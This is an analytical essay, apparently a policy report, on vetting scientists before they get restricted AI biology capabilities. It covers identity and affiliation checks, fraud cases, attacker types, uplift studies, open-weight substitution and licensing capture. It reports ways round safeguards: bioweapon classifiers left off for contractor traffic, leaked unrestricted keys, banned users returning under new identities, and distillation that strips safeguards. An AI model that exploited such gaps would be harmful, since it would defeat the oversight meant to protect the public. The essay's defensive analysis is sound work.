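Courts convicted 30 people in the first round of cases. In September 2025 prosecutors announced charges against 12 more in *Fraud Charges Filed Against 12 Defendants in Phase II of Operation Nightingale*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Florida. Prosecutors said those schemes involved about 7,300 fake diplomas. The schools, all now closed, once had official authority to issue diplomas.

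The case is a warning for schemes that rely on trusted institutions, such as the one Feldman and colleagues propose, because these schools were on the approved list. Biologists also take no national examination after their doctorate, so an AI company could not count on a later check to catch a dishonest university.

An AI company could look for evidence from outside the applicant's university. A virologist usually has papers with co-authors elsewhere, a thesis that other specialists have examined, and former colleagues who will answer an email. Such evidence takes longer to check than a licence number and works poorly for someone early in their career. Still, one conversation with a co-author at another institution may be better evidence than a second certificate from the applicant's own university.

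### Is it theirs?

A diploma carries a name but usually no photograph. If the founder's name is Maria Garcia, a university can confirm that a Maria Garcia earned a doctorate in virology there, but the AI company still has to work out whether the founder is that person. A date of birth helps if the university will confirm it.

Scientists who have changed their names have the opposite problem, because their genuine passports and diplomas show different names. Temoshok and colleagues address this with "trusted referees", trained staff who can settle cases that the normal process cannot. An automated system without such staff would turn away many people who changed their names when they married.

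ORCID, a free international register of researchers, reduces confusion over names by giving each person a permanent number to attach to papers, grants and jobs. Applicants can prove they control a record by logging in to ORCID during the check. A link isn't enough, because anyone can paste a link to somebody else's record. But anyone can open an ORCID account and fill in much of the record themselves, so the entries worth relying on are those that a university, funder or publisher has added. The record shows where each entry came from.

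Genetic databases have the most developed system for joining such facts together. The Global Alliance for Genomics and Health (GA4GH), an international standards body, has designed a digital "passport" for researchers who want to use data about people's genes. It is a bundle of digitally signed statements, called visas, each of which records one fact about the holder:

- the person's role at an institution, such as faculty or student;
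- recognition as a researcher who meets a stated standard;
- acceptance of a set of ethical rules;
- permission from a committee to use a particular dataset;
- a link between two accounts that belong to the same person.

The last kind links accounts that belong to the same person. A researcher might have a university account that proves they hold a post there and a separate account that has permission to use a dataset. If the researcher logs in to both, a trusted service can sign a visa that links them, and a database can then treat the post and the permission as belonging to one person. The link proves that somebody could open both accounts, which is strong evidence that the same person owns them unless someone has borrowed or stolen a password.

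An AI company could use the same method to link a passport check, a university login and an ORCID record. It would have to require the applicant to complete all three in one session, because otherwise each could be genuine but belong to a different person.

### Is it still current?

A doctorate in virology shows that the holder once trained in the field. It does not expire, so it doesn't show whether the holder left science in 2010 or lost a job last month for misconduct. The applicant's current post is much better evidence of what they do now.

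Licence registers record when somebody loses a licence, but the update can come late. After the authorities announced the first nursing arrests, states had to track down the people with fake diplomas one at a time. McKnight's reported that boards in Washington, Delaware and Georgia had withdrawn 65 licences or asked the holders to give them up.

GA4GH is more careful about information that may be out of date. Every visa has an expiry date and also records when the institution made the underlying statement. The date of the statement matters because a system can issue a new visa based on an old statement. In an example in the specification, a Stanford official confirms a faculty post in February 2019, and the visa containing that statement is issued in late January 2020 and lasts two weeks. Someone who saw only the visa's issue and expiry dates would not know that the information was nearly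 a year old.

A database can therefore set its own limit on the age of a statement. Access must end by whichever comes first:

*the visa's expiry date, or the date of the statement plus the maximum age.*

Suppose an AI company accepts a university's confirmation of a scientist's post for only 12 months, and the university gave it eight months ago. If the scientist now applies for six months' access, the confirmation would be 14 months old by the end, so the company should either grant four months or ask the university to confirm the post again.

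Shorter limits catch people who leave their jobs, but they also create work. If a company rechecks 20,000 scientists every month, their universities will have to answer 240,000 requests a year, which is only practical if computers answer them.

### Does the applicant belong to the organisation?

Universities can already confirm affiliation automatically through single sign-on. A scientist who wants to use an outside service signs in on their own university's login page, and the university sends the service a signed message confirming that this person is a member of staff or a student. The service never receives the password, and a well-run university closes the account when the person leaves. For scientists at large institutions, this is probably the best affiliation check available, because it is cheap and relies on records that the university has to maintain anyway.

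Its weakness is that universities use the same words differently. GA4GH warns that "faculty" can mean a researcher, a teacher, or someone in education who works with students. A message that an applicant is faculty at a medical school could describe a virologist or a lecturer in medical history.

Researcher status is meant to be more informative. *A report on GA4GH researcher ID* describes three tiers of genetic data: public, restricted to "bona fide" researchers and clinicians, and controlled, where a committee must approve each request. ELIXIR, a European organisation for biological data, offers two ways into the middle tier through its *Bona fide researcher service*. A scientist's home institution can confirm through its login that they are a researcher, or a researcher already confirmed this way can vouch for them.

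The start-up has no university login, and its email addresses prove little because anyone can register a web address, but an academic collaborator could vouch for the founder. ELIXIR lets people vouch for others only if their own institutions have confirmed them, so an impostor who gets in this way cannot then vouch for others.

GA4GH visas also record who made a statement. It can come from the researcher, a colleague, an institution's computer system, an official with authority to bind the institution, or the committee that controls a dataset. An AI company could accept a statement from the computer system for routine research but require one from an official for work on dangerous viruses. A visa that does not record who made the statement should count for very little.

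The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) checks researchers' affiliations before giving them access to the 28 repositories of human genetic data it controls. Applicants must be tenure-track professors or senior scientists, have authorisation from their institutions, and describe their research. *Genetic Data From Over 20,000 U.S. Children Misused for ‘Race Science’* (McIntire, 2026) reported that in 2024 a researcher in China, where the rules forbid sharing the data, got some by faking an affiliation with an American university. NIH says it has since made changes that will prevent such incidents.

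McIntire found at least 63 cases since 2007 in which NIH data was improperly released, used for unapproved purposes or left open to theft. NIH approved more than 92,000 requests in that time, so it recorded about one incident for every 1,460 approvals. That rate seems reassuringly low, and many of the 63 cases did not involve false affiliations.

But the true number is unknown. *Human Genomic Data* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), a federal watchdog, finds that NIH learns of violations through researchers' progress updates, self-reports and whistleblowers, and may be missing those nobody reports. An impostor is unlikely to file an honest progress update. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that NIH confirmed 40 violations between 2018 and 2024 and told the GAO that none was linked to an adversarial country. The period ended in May 2024, so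 the faked affiliation may have been discovered too late to be included, but the case shows that such an assurance can quickly become outdated.

Tests of DNA suppliers have also found customer checks that let through orders they should have stopped.

### Who will use the account tomorrow?

All the checks so far describe the applicant on the day of the application. Afterwards the company sees only somebody logging in.

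A hardware passkey is the best protection against account theft. It is a small device, or part of a phone or laptop, that stores a secret key and uses it to answer a challenge from the website. The key never leaves the device, so a criminal who tricks the user into visiting a fake website has no password to steal. OpenAI has required passkeys since 1 September for individual members of its cybersecurity programme, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Members who refuse keep ordinary ChatGPT but lose the extra capabilities.

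A passkey proves that someone has the right device, but not that the person using it is the verified scientist. Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told IT Brew that criminals can also take over a machine that is already logged in. She recommends monitoring each account for unusual activity. A company might notice, for example, that a structural biologist who normally works in Boston in the daytime has started asking about virus transmission at night from another country.

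Colleagues are a more ordinary problem than criminals. UK Biobank holds health and genetic information on about half a million British volunteers and lets approved scientists analyse it with names and addresses removed. In April 2026 it learned that someone was offering its data for sale on a Chinese shopping site, and it found three listings. According to the investigation by UK Biobank (2026), two of them led back to people who had never registered as researchers:

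- At one hospital, a postgraduate had used the login of a colleague on an approved project.
- At another, a temporary employee had got in through a registered researcher's account.

The projects and the registered researchers had passed the approval process. The investigation relied heavily on what the lead scientists said about their own teams and, by its own account, had little chance to verify this independently. UK Biobank banned the institutions involved and believes that nobody bought the data.

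NIH had a related failure that didn't require a borrowed password. McIntire reports that people who were ineligible for data on children's brain development got it through an American professor whom NIH had approved. A check of researcher status had worked against some of the same group when British authorities blocked them from a genetic repository as "not bona fide researchers".

UK Biobank's main remedy was to control what leaves its system. It closed its analysis platform and will not reopen it until staff or software can inspect everything a researcher wants to download. It expects these checks to make a repeat impossible, regardless of who is using the platform.

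An AI company cannot easily copy that remedy, because a geneticist can do useful work on UK Biobank's computers and take away only a table of averages, but a virologist who asks a model how to stabilise a protein needs to read the answer. The closest equivalent would be the secured sites where scientists use a model in person. For everyone else, the company could give each person a separate account, forbid sharing, and occasionally ask for a new live photo to compare with the one from the original identity check. That would catch some borrowed accounts, but it would not stop a colleague from reading the answers on the scientist's screen.

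### Why Anthropic cut everyone off in June

The US government's order against foreign nationals suddenly tested what a company knows about its users. It reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, took effect immediately and covered even the company's own foreign employees, according to the *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that Anthropic published that evening.

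To comply with the order by blocking foreigners, Anthropic needed to know which users were foreign. It had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so it suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then, Americans whom the order allowed to use the model had been without it for nearly three weeks.

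Online services normally can't establish a user's nationality from the information they hold. An internet address gives a rough location, and a payment card shows where somebody banks. A rule based on location would misclassify both a French virologist in Boston and an American one in Paris. Anthropic described the model as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, so the company could not have checked everyone's passport over a weekend. Many Americans have no passport, and an ordinary driving licence does not show citizenship.

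Earlier identity checks might not have helped. Temoshok and colleagues recommend collecting a name, date of birth, address and government identification number. Their list omits nationality, and they advise against collecting more than a service needs. A company could have followed the standard and still been unable to obey the June order without cutting everyone off.

Anthropic had to suspend Mythos 5 too, although it had given the model to only a small number of trusted partners. It had evidently vetted these organisations without learning the nationality of each person there who used the model. A company that checks only the employer will have the same difficulty enforcing any rule about individuals, whether it concerns their citizenship, training or criminal record.

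A company could prepare for such orders by recording many more facts about its users, but it would then hold a large store of passport copies that thieves could steal. A better arrangement would follow GA4GH's design, in which a visa should contain only what a database needs for its decision. A trusted checker could inspect the passport and send the company a signed statement of citizenship without a copy of the document. Even then, the company would have to limit the extra check to people who want restricted capabilities, because asking hundreds of millions of people to prove their nationality in case a government later wants to know would be disproportionate.

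### How many honest people a check turns away

Attackers are so rare that most of the people an entry check stops are honest, a weakness it shares with monitoring software. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 100,000 people apply for access to restricted biology and 10 of them intend harm. The company's check catches 90% of the malicious applicants and wrongly rejects 5% of the honest ones.

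With 10 attackers among 100,000 applicants, the check stops 9 and admits 1. It also rejects 5% of the 99,990 legitimate applicants, or about 5,000 people. Only 9 of the roughly 5,009 rejected applicants, about 1 in 560, are attackers.

The 90% figure is also optimistic, because identity and qualification checks catch people who lie about who they are, but an attacker who really holds the job they claim would pass them all.

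A second check can help in two ways, depending on how the company uses the result. The two checks are assumed here to have the same error rates and to make mistakes independently of each other.

| Rule | Attackers admitted | Legitimate users rejected | Share of rejections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 1 | About 5,000 | 1 in 560 |
| Applicants must pass both checks | 0.1 | About 9,750 | 1 in 990 |
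| Applicants who fail the first check can get in by passing the second | 1.9 | About 250 | 1 in 32 |

If applicants must pass both checks, an attacker with a 10% chance of passing each has a 1% chance of passing both. With 10 attackers in each round of applications, the company would expect to admit one attacker every ten rounds. But nearly twice as many honest applicants would be rejected, because they could fail either check.

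If applicants who fail the first check can take a second, only 0.25% of honest applicants fail both and are rejected. But attackers also get a second try, so the expected number of attackers admitted rises from 1 to 1.9.

The second chance also takes much less staff time. If each extra review takes two hours, the company needs about 10,000 hours to re-examine the 5,000 people who failed. Requiring everyone to pass both checks means reviewing the 95,000 who passed the first, which takes 190,000 hours, or about 100 full-time staff for a year.

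These gains disappear if both checks fail in the same cases. If a nursing board had asked the Florida schools for a transcript to confirm a diploma, it would have received a second false document from the same source. The national examination was independent of the schools, so it could catch people whom the paperwork did not. For a biologist, a university login and a letter from the head of department both depend on the university. A live identity check and a conversation with a co-author at another institution are more likely to fail for different reasons.

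The right rule depends on what the access allows. For routine protein design, a company should let applicants who fail one check try the other, because one more attacker would gain little, while refusing access to 5,000 scientists would do them considerable harm. For the most dangerous projects, it should require applicants to pass both checks. If only 500 scientists ever need such access, this stricter rule would wrongly reject about 49 of them, few enough for experienced staff to reconsider each case.

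## Which attackers would a credential gate stop?

A credential gate would keep out most people without a scientific job, but few of those who have one. Its value therefore depends on who the likely attackers are and how much an AI model would help each of them. A gate also achieves little against someone who can get the same help from an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's permission.

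### Four kinds of attacker

The last column of this table assumes that the company checks identity and current affiliation without the errors that let some impostors through.

| Attacker | What they start with | Would a gate keep them out? |
|---|---|---|
| Unskilled outsider | No biology training and no scientific post | Nearly always, unless they steal or borrow an account |
| Skilled outsider | Training but no current post, like a doctoral student who dropped out | Usually, but a check of degrees alone could admit them |
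| Credentialed insider | Training, a post and probably a laboratory | Rarely |
| State-backed team | Money, specialists, laboratories and real institutions to vouch for them | Only if the company excludes their country or institution and they find no way round |

Chan and colleagues expect AI to help these groups in different ways. Someone working alone gains information and advice on failed experiments, but still has to do the work by hand. An organised group can do more with the same advice because its members pool their skills and equipment. State-backed teams gain least relative to what they can already do, though even a small improvement could matter more because they have specialists and advanced laboratories.

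### What novices gain

The largest laboratory trial of novices is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), in which Hong, Kleinman and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people to work with AI models from mid-2025 or with the internet alone. The tasks were modelled on the steps of making a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it.

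So few people succeeded that the trial cannot rule out a large effect in either direction. AI might have cut the success rate by three quarters or multiplied it by 2.6. AI seemed to help people grow cells. Among those who stayed to the end, 80% of the AI group managed it, compared with 63% of the internet group. That was the only task with a clear difference, and one such result among several tasks could be luck.

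Novices gain much more when the work stays on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of hard questions about laboratory problems, novices averaged 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it. Virologists answering questions in their own specialities averaged 22.1%, according to Chan and colleagues. The two groups worked under different conditions, so this does not prove that a novice with AI beats a virologist, but the gap between them on written questions has narrowed.

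Results on written plans have also changed quickly. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares several trials. Two from 2024, one with 15 teams and one with 30 experts, found no significant uplift. In 2025, people who planned with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as people with only the internet, and those who used Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.7 times as high.

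The models in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial are now well over a year old, and beginners might do better with a current model. Hands-on skill may also be less of an obstacle than many people assume. In Anthropic's small 2024 pilot, even the participants without AI did surprisingly well, although the procedures were basic. Robots could also remove some of the manual work. Chan and colleagues describe three laboratory tests in which a robot assembled DNA correctly by following instructions written by an OpenAI model.

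For now, the evidence suggests that AI gives unskilled outsiders much better answers but does not reliably let them carry out the work. A credential gate excludes these outsiders most easily, so it is most effective against the attackers who are currently least able to use the capabilities it restricts.

### What trained biologists gain

AI models already outscore specialists on some written tests. The best model in the original Virology Capabilities Test answered 43.8% of questions correctly, about twice the virologists' average. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that Claude had risen from below the expert score to comfortably above it within a year. More recently, SecureBio tested an unreleased model that scored higher than every other model SecureBio had tried. The test's questions are about what went wrong in an experiment, so a high score does not show that a model could guide a whole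 project.

Trained people may gain more from such a model than novices do, because they can ask precise questions and notice wrong answers. In a 2024 OpenAI trial, access to GPT-4 raised the accuracy of experts' answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and students' answers by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. Anthropic has since found a significant gain in its tests of Claude Mythos Preview, where biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 with the model and 0.37 with the internet alone, though even their best plans were not fully workable. Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of AI help for trained biologists.

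If this pattern holds, the most worrying people outside recognised institutions are those with some training. A former doctoral student knows enough to use a model well and has no supervisor or colleagues to notice misuse. This person would get access from a company that accepts an old degree as sufficient, but not from one that requires a current post. That is a good security reason to rely on affiliation, even though it would also exclude honest scientists between jobs.

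### Anthropic's August 2026 risk report

Anthropic uses two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use known weapons. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) reports that Anthropic first added protections against this with Claude Opus 4 in 2025, as a precaution. A model crosses the higher threshold if it can replace the scarce expertise that a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon.

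In its 14 August Risk Report, Anthropic acted as though its best models had crossed the lower threshold but not the higher one, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The company rated the risk from both kinds of weapon as low but still applies safeguards against both. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* (2026) argues from this that developers need warning levels between the two thresholds, based on how far a model removes particular obstacles to making a weapon.

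For new weapons, Anthropic broke the danger into steps and estimated the chance of each. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, gives the figures:

- a 1–10% chance that a given well-resourced actor makes the attempt;
- a 1–10% chance that an attempt produces something much worse than Covid-19;
- a 5–20% chance per decade that somebody then releases it, on purpose or by accident.

Multiplying the highest figures gives a 0.2% chance per actor per decade, and multiplying the lowest gives 0.0005%. With ten such actors, the total chance would be between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50 per decade, which matches the range Mowshowitz reports. The top of that range is 400 times the bottom, so the calculation is more useful for showing which steps matter than for prediction.

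Mowshowitz thinks several of the figures are too low. Anthropic accepts that some states probably have weapons programmes already, which makes a 10% ceiling on attempts hard to defend for large countries. The chance of success should also rise as models improve. The evidence behind the higher threshold is also thin. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination* examined how Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 in September, and found that Anthropic's human tests may have involved fewer than ten experts and that only three gave feedback on chemical weapons.

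A credential gate works much better at the lower threshold, which concerns people with modest training, because most of them have no laboratory to vouch for them. The teams at the higher threshold have money and specialists, and can usually produce any credential a company asks for. As models get closer to helping with new weapons, a gate will therefore protect against a smaller share of the danger.

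The August report also disclosed a way around the safeguards that didn't involve customers. For eleven months, Anthropic ran contractors' conversations without its biology classifiers, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Mowshowitz reports that about 50,000 people took part and that the filters were off because their traffic was labelled as internal. In another incident, a few contractors obtained a key that gave them unrestricted use of Mythos Preview. Anthropic reviewed the logs of that incident and judged the risk low. But a check on customers doesn't cover people who get access to a model by working for its developer.

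### Who carried out past attacks

Three well-known groups or individuals have used or tried to use biological weapons since the 1980s, and all had some kind of genuine credential.

In 1984, followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh contaminated salad bars in The Dalles, Oregon, hoping to keep voters at home during a local election. They made 751 people ill and killed nobody. Ma Anand Puja, a nurse who ran the medical services at their commune, played a leading part. The commune's licensed medical laboratory had bought the bacteria openly from a commercial supplier.

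Puja would have passed a check of identity and professional licence. She might have failed a check of purpose, since a small clinic has little need for advanced virology and Anthropic's biology programme is for biomedical research. But the group's attack was crude and needed no advanced help, so denying the group access to an AI model would probably have changed nothing.

The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had far more ambition and money. In 1995 it released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people. It had earlier tried several times to attack people with biological weapons, apparently without harming anyone. Seiichi Endo, who led the biological work, had studied virology as a graduate student at Kyoto University but left to join the sect before finishing his doctorate. Masami Tsuchiya, its chief chemist, had a master's degree from the University of Tsukuba.

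Endo is the clearest historical example of a skilled outsider. As a student, he would have qualified for access through his university, but once he left he would have failed a check of current affiliation. But Aum was a legally recognised religious organisation that ran a hospital, had licensed doctors as members, and bought supplies through companies it controlled. A gate that vets organisations might have rejected the sect itself but admitted one of its companies.

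Aum's failures are also the best historical argument for a credential gate. The sect had money, premises and some training, but its biologists kept making mistakes that a good adviser might have spotted. An AI model that answers questions about failed experiments would have offered that kind of help.

The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States and made 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist with a doctorate who had worked at the army's main biodefence laboratory for about two decades. He killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors could bring charges. In 2011 a National Research Council committee found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from.

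If the FBI was right that Bruce Ivins mailed the anthrax letters in 2001, no credential gate would have stopped him. He had the degree, the job, and a legitimate anthrax vaccine project that would have justified almost any question he asked a model. A panel of psychiatrists later concluded that his medical history should have kept him out of the job. Laboratories now check scientists' suitability before giving them access to the most dangerous agents. Those checks might have caught his history, but an AI company has no access to medical records.

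Three cases are too few to estimate how many future attackers will have credentials. All three also date from before AI, when untrained people were likely to fail or give up early and so leave little trace. If models make it easier for untrained people to succeed, fewer future attackers may have training like that of Ivins and Endo. A gate would then replace the barrier that the difficulty of biology used to provide.

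### The scientists Anthropic cut off in 2026

Anthropic's five biology cases are the closest thing to recent evidence. The cases show who wanted restricted help and how they got it, but the scientists' intent is still unknown, and there is no proof in the cases that anyone was building a weapon.

Besides the work on chikungunya and bird flu, the cases involved a grant application about relatives of the smallpox virus and two projects on venoms and toxins. The grant application came from a customer of a reseller, which sold access to Claude through its own accounts. Claude Opus 5 drafted the whole application in about an hour. The classifiers did not block it because its stated aim was to weaken a virus. They also let most of the toxin work through because Anthropic had designed them to stop novices from recreating known weapons.

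Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, a think tank, took a darker view of the findings than Anthropic did. Volz reported that Weber had read them before publication and called them "chilling". But Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states and found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, so a rule that treated all such researchers as attackers would usually be wrong.

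These scientists would have failed Anthropic's checks, mainly because they worked in countries where the company does not offer Claude. Anthropic can apply that restriction without checking anyone's qualifications. If they had worked in Boston, their jobs, grants and laboratories would have made them strong applicants.

Banning them had a limited effect. The operator of the platform in the chikungunya case was back within days, and within weeks was using ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities. A gate has an advantage here, because getting an approved account for a restricted model should be harder than opening a consumer one. Anthropic found no misuse involving Fable or Mythos, apart from one case in which another developer was copying the model's abilities. That is encouraging but weak evidence, because Fable blocked almost all biology requests for part of that time and few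 people had access to Mythos.

The restrictions also reduced the help that people got. The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. The classifiers blocked the riskiest requests on better models, so the work ended up on two of the weakest models. Anthropic judged that the researcher had received mostly clerical help. The researcher could have switched to a strong open-weight model if one had been as easy to use.

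### How long a gate stays useful

Substitution happens when someone excluded by a gate gets the same ability from another source. Open-weight models are the hardest source to control because the developer cannot take back copies people have already downloaded.

The best open-weight models are close behind the models that companies sell to the public. The non-profit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and found it only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biology and cybersecurity tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the dual-use biology tasks.

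The gap between open and closed models was already small a year earlier. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) recounts that when OpenAI prepared to release an open-weight model in August 2025, the model scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on a test of practical laboratory knowledge. Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well.

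Neither comparison included Mythos, the model behind Anthropic's biology gate. Mowshowitz describes the jump from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview as equal to several rounds of releases, so open models probably trail Mythos by more than they trail Opus. Such a lead makes a gate useful. If GLM-5.2 could do everything Mythos can, checking biologists' credentials would only inconvenience them.

Competitors may be shortening that lead through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one, in this case Claude. Anthropic says seven Chinese laboratories have done this without permission since February, and attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. In Anthropic's research, a model trained this way could gain dangerous biological abilities even when the copied answers contained little biology. Such a model would not inherit Claude's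 safeguards. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping its rivals, but if the finding is right, restricting biology answers while selling the rest of the model protects the restricted ability less than it seems to.

How long a gate stays useful also depends on what the attacker needs. An attacker who needs a fixed level of help, such as enough to recreate a known weapon, can wait until an open model provides it. The latest model may always help someone trying to create a new weapon, so a gate stays useful against them as long as open models lag behind. But such an attacker is more likely to be a well-resourced team, which has the best chance of getting past the gate.

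State-backed teams can also use AI models without anyone's permission. In one of Anthropic's cases on conventional weapons, a researcher with links to Chinese military institutions used Claude alongside a model running on an internal network. If Anthropic had refused access from the start, the project would have lost the better model but could still have used the other.

Even a temporary lead over open models helps if defenders use the time. If open models match Mythos 5.2 nine months after its release in November 2026, an outsider could get the same help in August 2027, two months before the new American rules on DNA screening take full effect. If open models took a year instead, the rules would already be in full effect.

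The tests that developers run before releasing an open model may not prevent a gradual increase in the help available to attackers. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial with human participants that the company Reflection ran before releasing its open-weight model Beam. The trial tested whether Beam would help a novice attacker plan how to recreate a virus more than Kimi K3, a rival model, would. This comparison makes sense for a single release, since a model that adds nothing to what people already have creates little new risk. But if every developer compares its model only with the last one, each small improvement can look acceptable while the total help available keeps growing.

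### How many attempts a gate would deny

To see how these factors interact, suppose, using invented figures, that people make 100 attempts to get dangerous help from a restricted model, and that 70 of those attempts come from outsiders, skilled or unskilled.

| Attacker | Attempts | Share the gate blocks | Attempts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders | 70 | 90% | 63 |
| Insiders | 20 | 10% | 2 |
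| State-backed teams | 10 | 30% | 3 |
| Total | 100 | | 68 |

Some of the people behind the 68 blocked attempts will find the ability elsewhere. The number who really go without it is:

*attempts denied = attempts blocked × (1 − share who find a substitute)*

The gate denies the ability to about 48 of the original 100 if 30% of the people it blocks find a substitute, but to only about 7 if 90% do. It blocks the same people in both cases, so a company that counted only refusals would see no difference.

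The other inputs change the result much less.

| Change to the starting figures | Blocked | Denied, if 30% find a substitute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68 | 48 |
| The gate blocks 70% of outsiders instead of 90% | 54 | 38 |
| The gate blocks 50% of insiders instead of 10% | 76 | 53 |
| The gate blocks 60% of state-backed teams instead of 30% | 71 | 50 |
| Outsiders make 40 attempts and insiders 50 | 44 | 31 |

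How many attempts a credential gate stops therefore depends most on whether blocked users can find a substitute. Blocking five times as many insiders would be very hard for any vetting system, and it would stop only about six more attempts. If 90% of blocked users can find a substitute, it would stop less than one more.

Counting attempts also overstates a gate's benefit, because some attackers are much more likely to succeed than others. Suppose that with the model's help an outsider succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, an insider once in 50 and a state-backed team once in 20. The 100 attempts would then lead to about one successful attack on average, and outsiders would account for only 7% of that risk. With 30% substitution, the gate denies help to nearly half of all attempts but prevents about 18% of successful attacks. Even that estimate is generous to the gate, because it assumes that insiders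 and states would fail without the model.

The mix of attackers is the input we know least about. Nobody has a count of attempts, the famous cases are few and old, and people who gave up early don't appear in any record. The success rates are almost as uncertain. A company could reasonably assume many more insiders than there are in this example, and no existing evidence would prove it wrong.

AI companies can do more to measure substitution. Whenever a strong open-weight model is released, a company could give it the same biology tests as its own restricted model to see which abilities are still scarce. The results would show what excluded people could get by switching, though not how many would switch. Where an open model has caught up on an ability, the gate no longer keeps much from attackers, and the company should consider opening that ability to everyone.

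## Who gains and who is shut out when entry is restricted

Licensing tends to raise the pay of existing licence holders and reduce the number of new ones. Most American studies support this, although one large study contradicts both findings. Licences also seem to help some workers whom employers would otherwise underrate. Nobody has yet measured similar effects in the AI access programmes, but the programmes share some of the features that let insiders shape licensing rules to their own benefit.

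### How capture works

Incumbent capture can begin with a sensible decision, such as asking dentists to write the standard for entering dentistry. Dentists tend to propose the training they had and to undervalue other ways of learning the work.

New licensing laws often include a grandfather clause that exempts people already in the trade. This is fair to someone who has done the job for 20 years, but it also takes away much of the reason the likeliest opponents would have to fight the law. The people who must meet the new standard have not entered the trade yet, and many don't know they will want to.

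Requirements can grow for the same reason. When American states added a fifth year of study for new accountants, existing accountants kept their licences. Insiders don't have to meet an increase like that, and they face fewer new competitors afterwards. *Analyzing the Influence of Occupational Licensing Duration and Grandfathering on Labor Market Outcomes* (Han and Kleiner, 2016) uses 75 years of data on 13 occupations that every state licenses. The longer a licensing law had been in force, the more the exempted and continuing workers earned. That fits the idea that requirements build up over time, though these occupations also changed in many other ways.

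A rule that applies equally to everyone can still favour large organisations. Suppose it requires each company to employ a compliance officer, at $100,000 a year. That comes to $20 per scientist at a company with 5,000 scientists and $20,000 per scientist at a company with five. The large company will gain from the rule even if it sincerely thinks the rule makes everyone safer.

### Dentists and teeth whitening

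A dispute over teeth whitening led to the U.S. Supreme Court's ruling in *North Carolina Bd. of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015). Six of the eight members of the board that licensed dentists in North Carolina were practising dentists elected by the state's dentists. A dental hygienist held the seventh seat, and the governor appointed a consumer to the eighth. No public official could remove an elected member.

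Dentists in the state began whitening teeth in the 1990s, and most of the board's members earned substantial fees from it. By 2003, people without dental licences were offering the service for less. According to the full opinion on FindLaw, dentists then complained to the board, mostly about their new rivals' low prices, and few mentioned any danger to customers. The board put a dentist in charge of the investigation, and neither its hygienist member nor its consumer member took part.

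From 2006 the board sent at least 47 letters telling whitening businesses and manufacturers to stop. In many of them it warned that unlicensed dentistry was a crime, although state law did not specify that teeth whitening was dentistry. The board also suggested that shopping malls consider expelling whitening kiosks. Non-dentists stopped offering the service in the state. If the board had made a formal rule instead, an independent state commission would have had to review it.

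The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, ruled that the board had illegally restrained trade. It rejected the board's safety argument because it had seen a good deal of evidence that non-dentists could whiten teeth safely. The board argued that competition law did not apply to it because it was a state agency. The Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that a board controlled by people active in the market is exempt only if the state actively supervises it.

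Justice Anthony Kennedy, who wrote the opinion, was concerned about the "structural risk" that people in the dentists' position will confuse their own interests with the state's goals, perhaps without noticing. He did not accuse the dentists of bad faith. Justice Samuel Alito dissented. He thought that a state agency remained one whoever sat on it, and that industries can capture regulators in many ways besides holding board seats. His point about capture also applies to AI companies, whose staff could defer to a large customer that has no formal say in the rules.

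The case is good evidence that capture happens, but not of how often it happens. The ruling also left licensing itself in place. North Carolina could still have let its dentists stop non-dentists from whitening teeth if a politically accountable official reviewed the decision.

### What licensing costs workers and customers

*Analyzing the Extent and Influence of Occupational Licensing on the Labor Market* (Kleiner and Krueger, 2013) used a 2008 survey of about 2,500 people and found that workers with a licence earned about 18% more than similar workers without one. The pay gap for government certification was much smaller. People who get licences may be more able or determined in ways the survey did not record, which could explain part of the 18% difference.

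In *How Much of Barrier to Entry is Occupational Licensing?*, Blair and Chung (2019) estimated that licensing reduced the number of workers in an occupation by 17–27%. They compared places on either side of state borders where one state licensed the occupation and the other did not. Neighbouring places usually have similar economies, so a sudden difference in the number of workers at the border probably comes from the law. The reduction was smaller among Black workers than among white workers.

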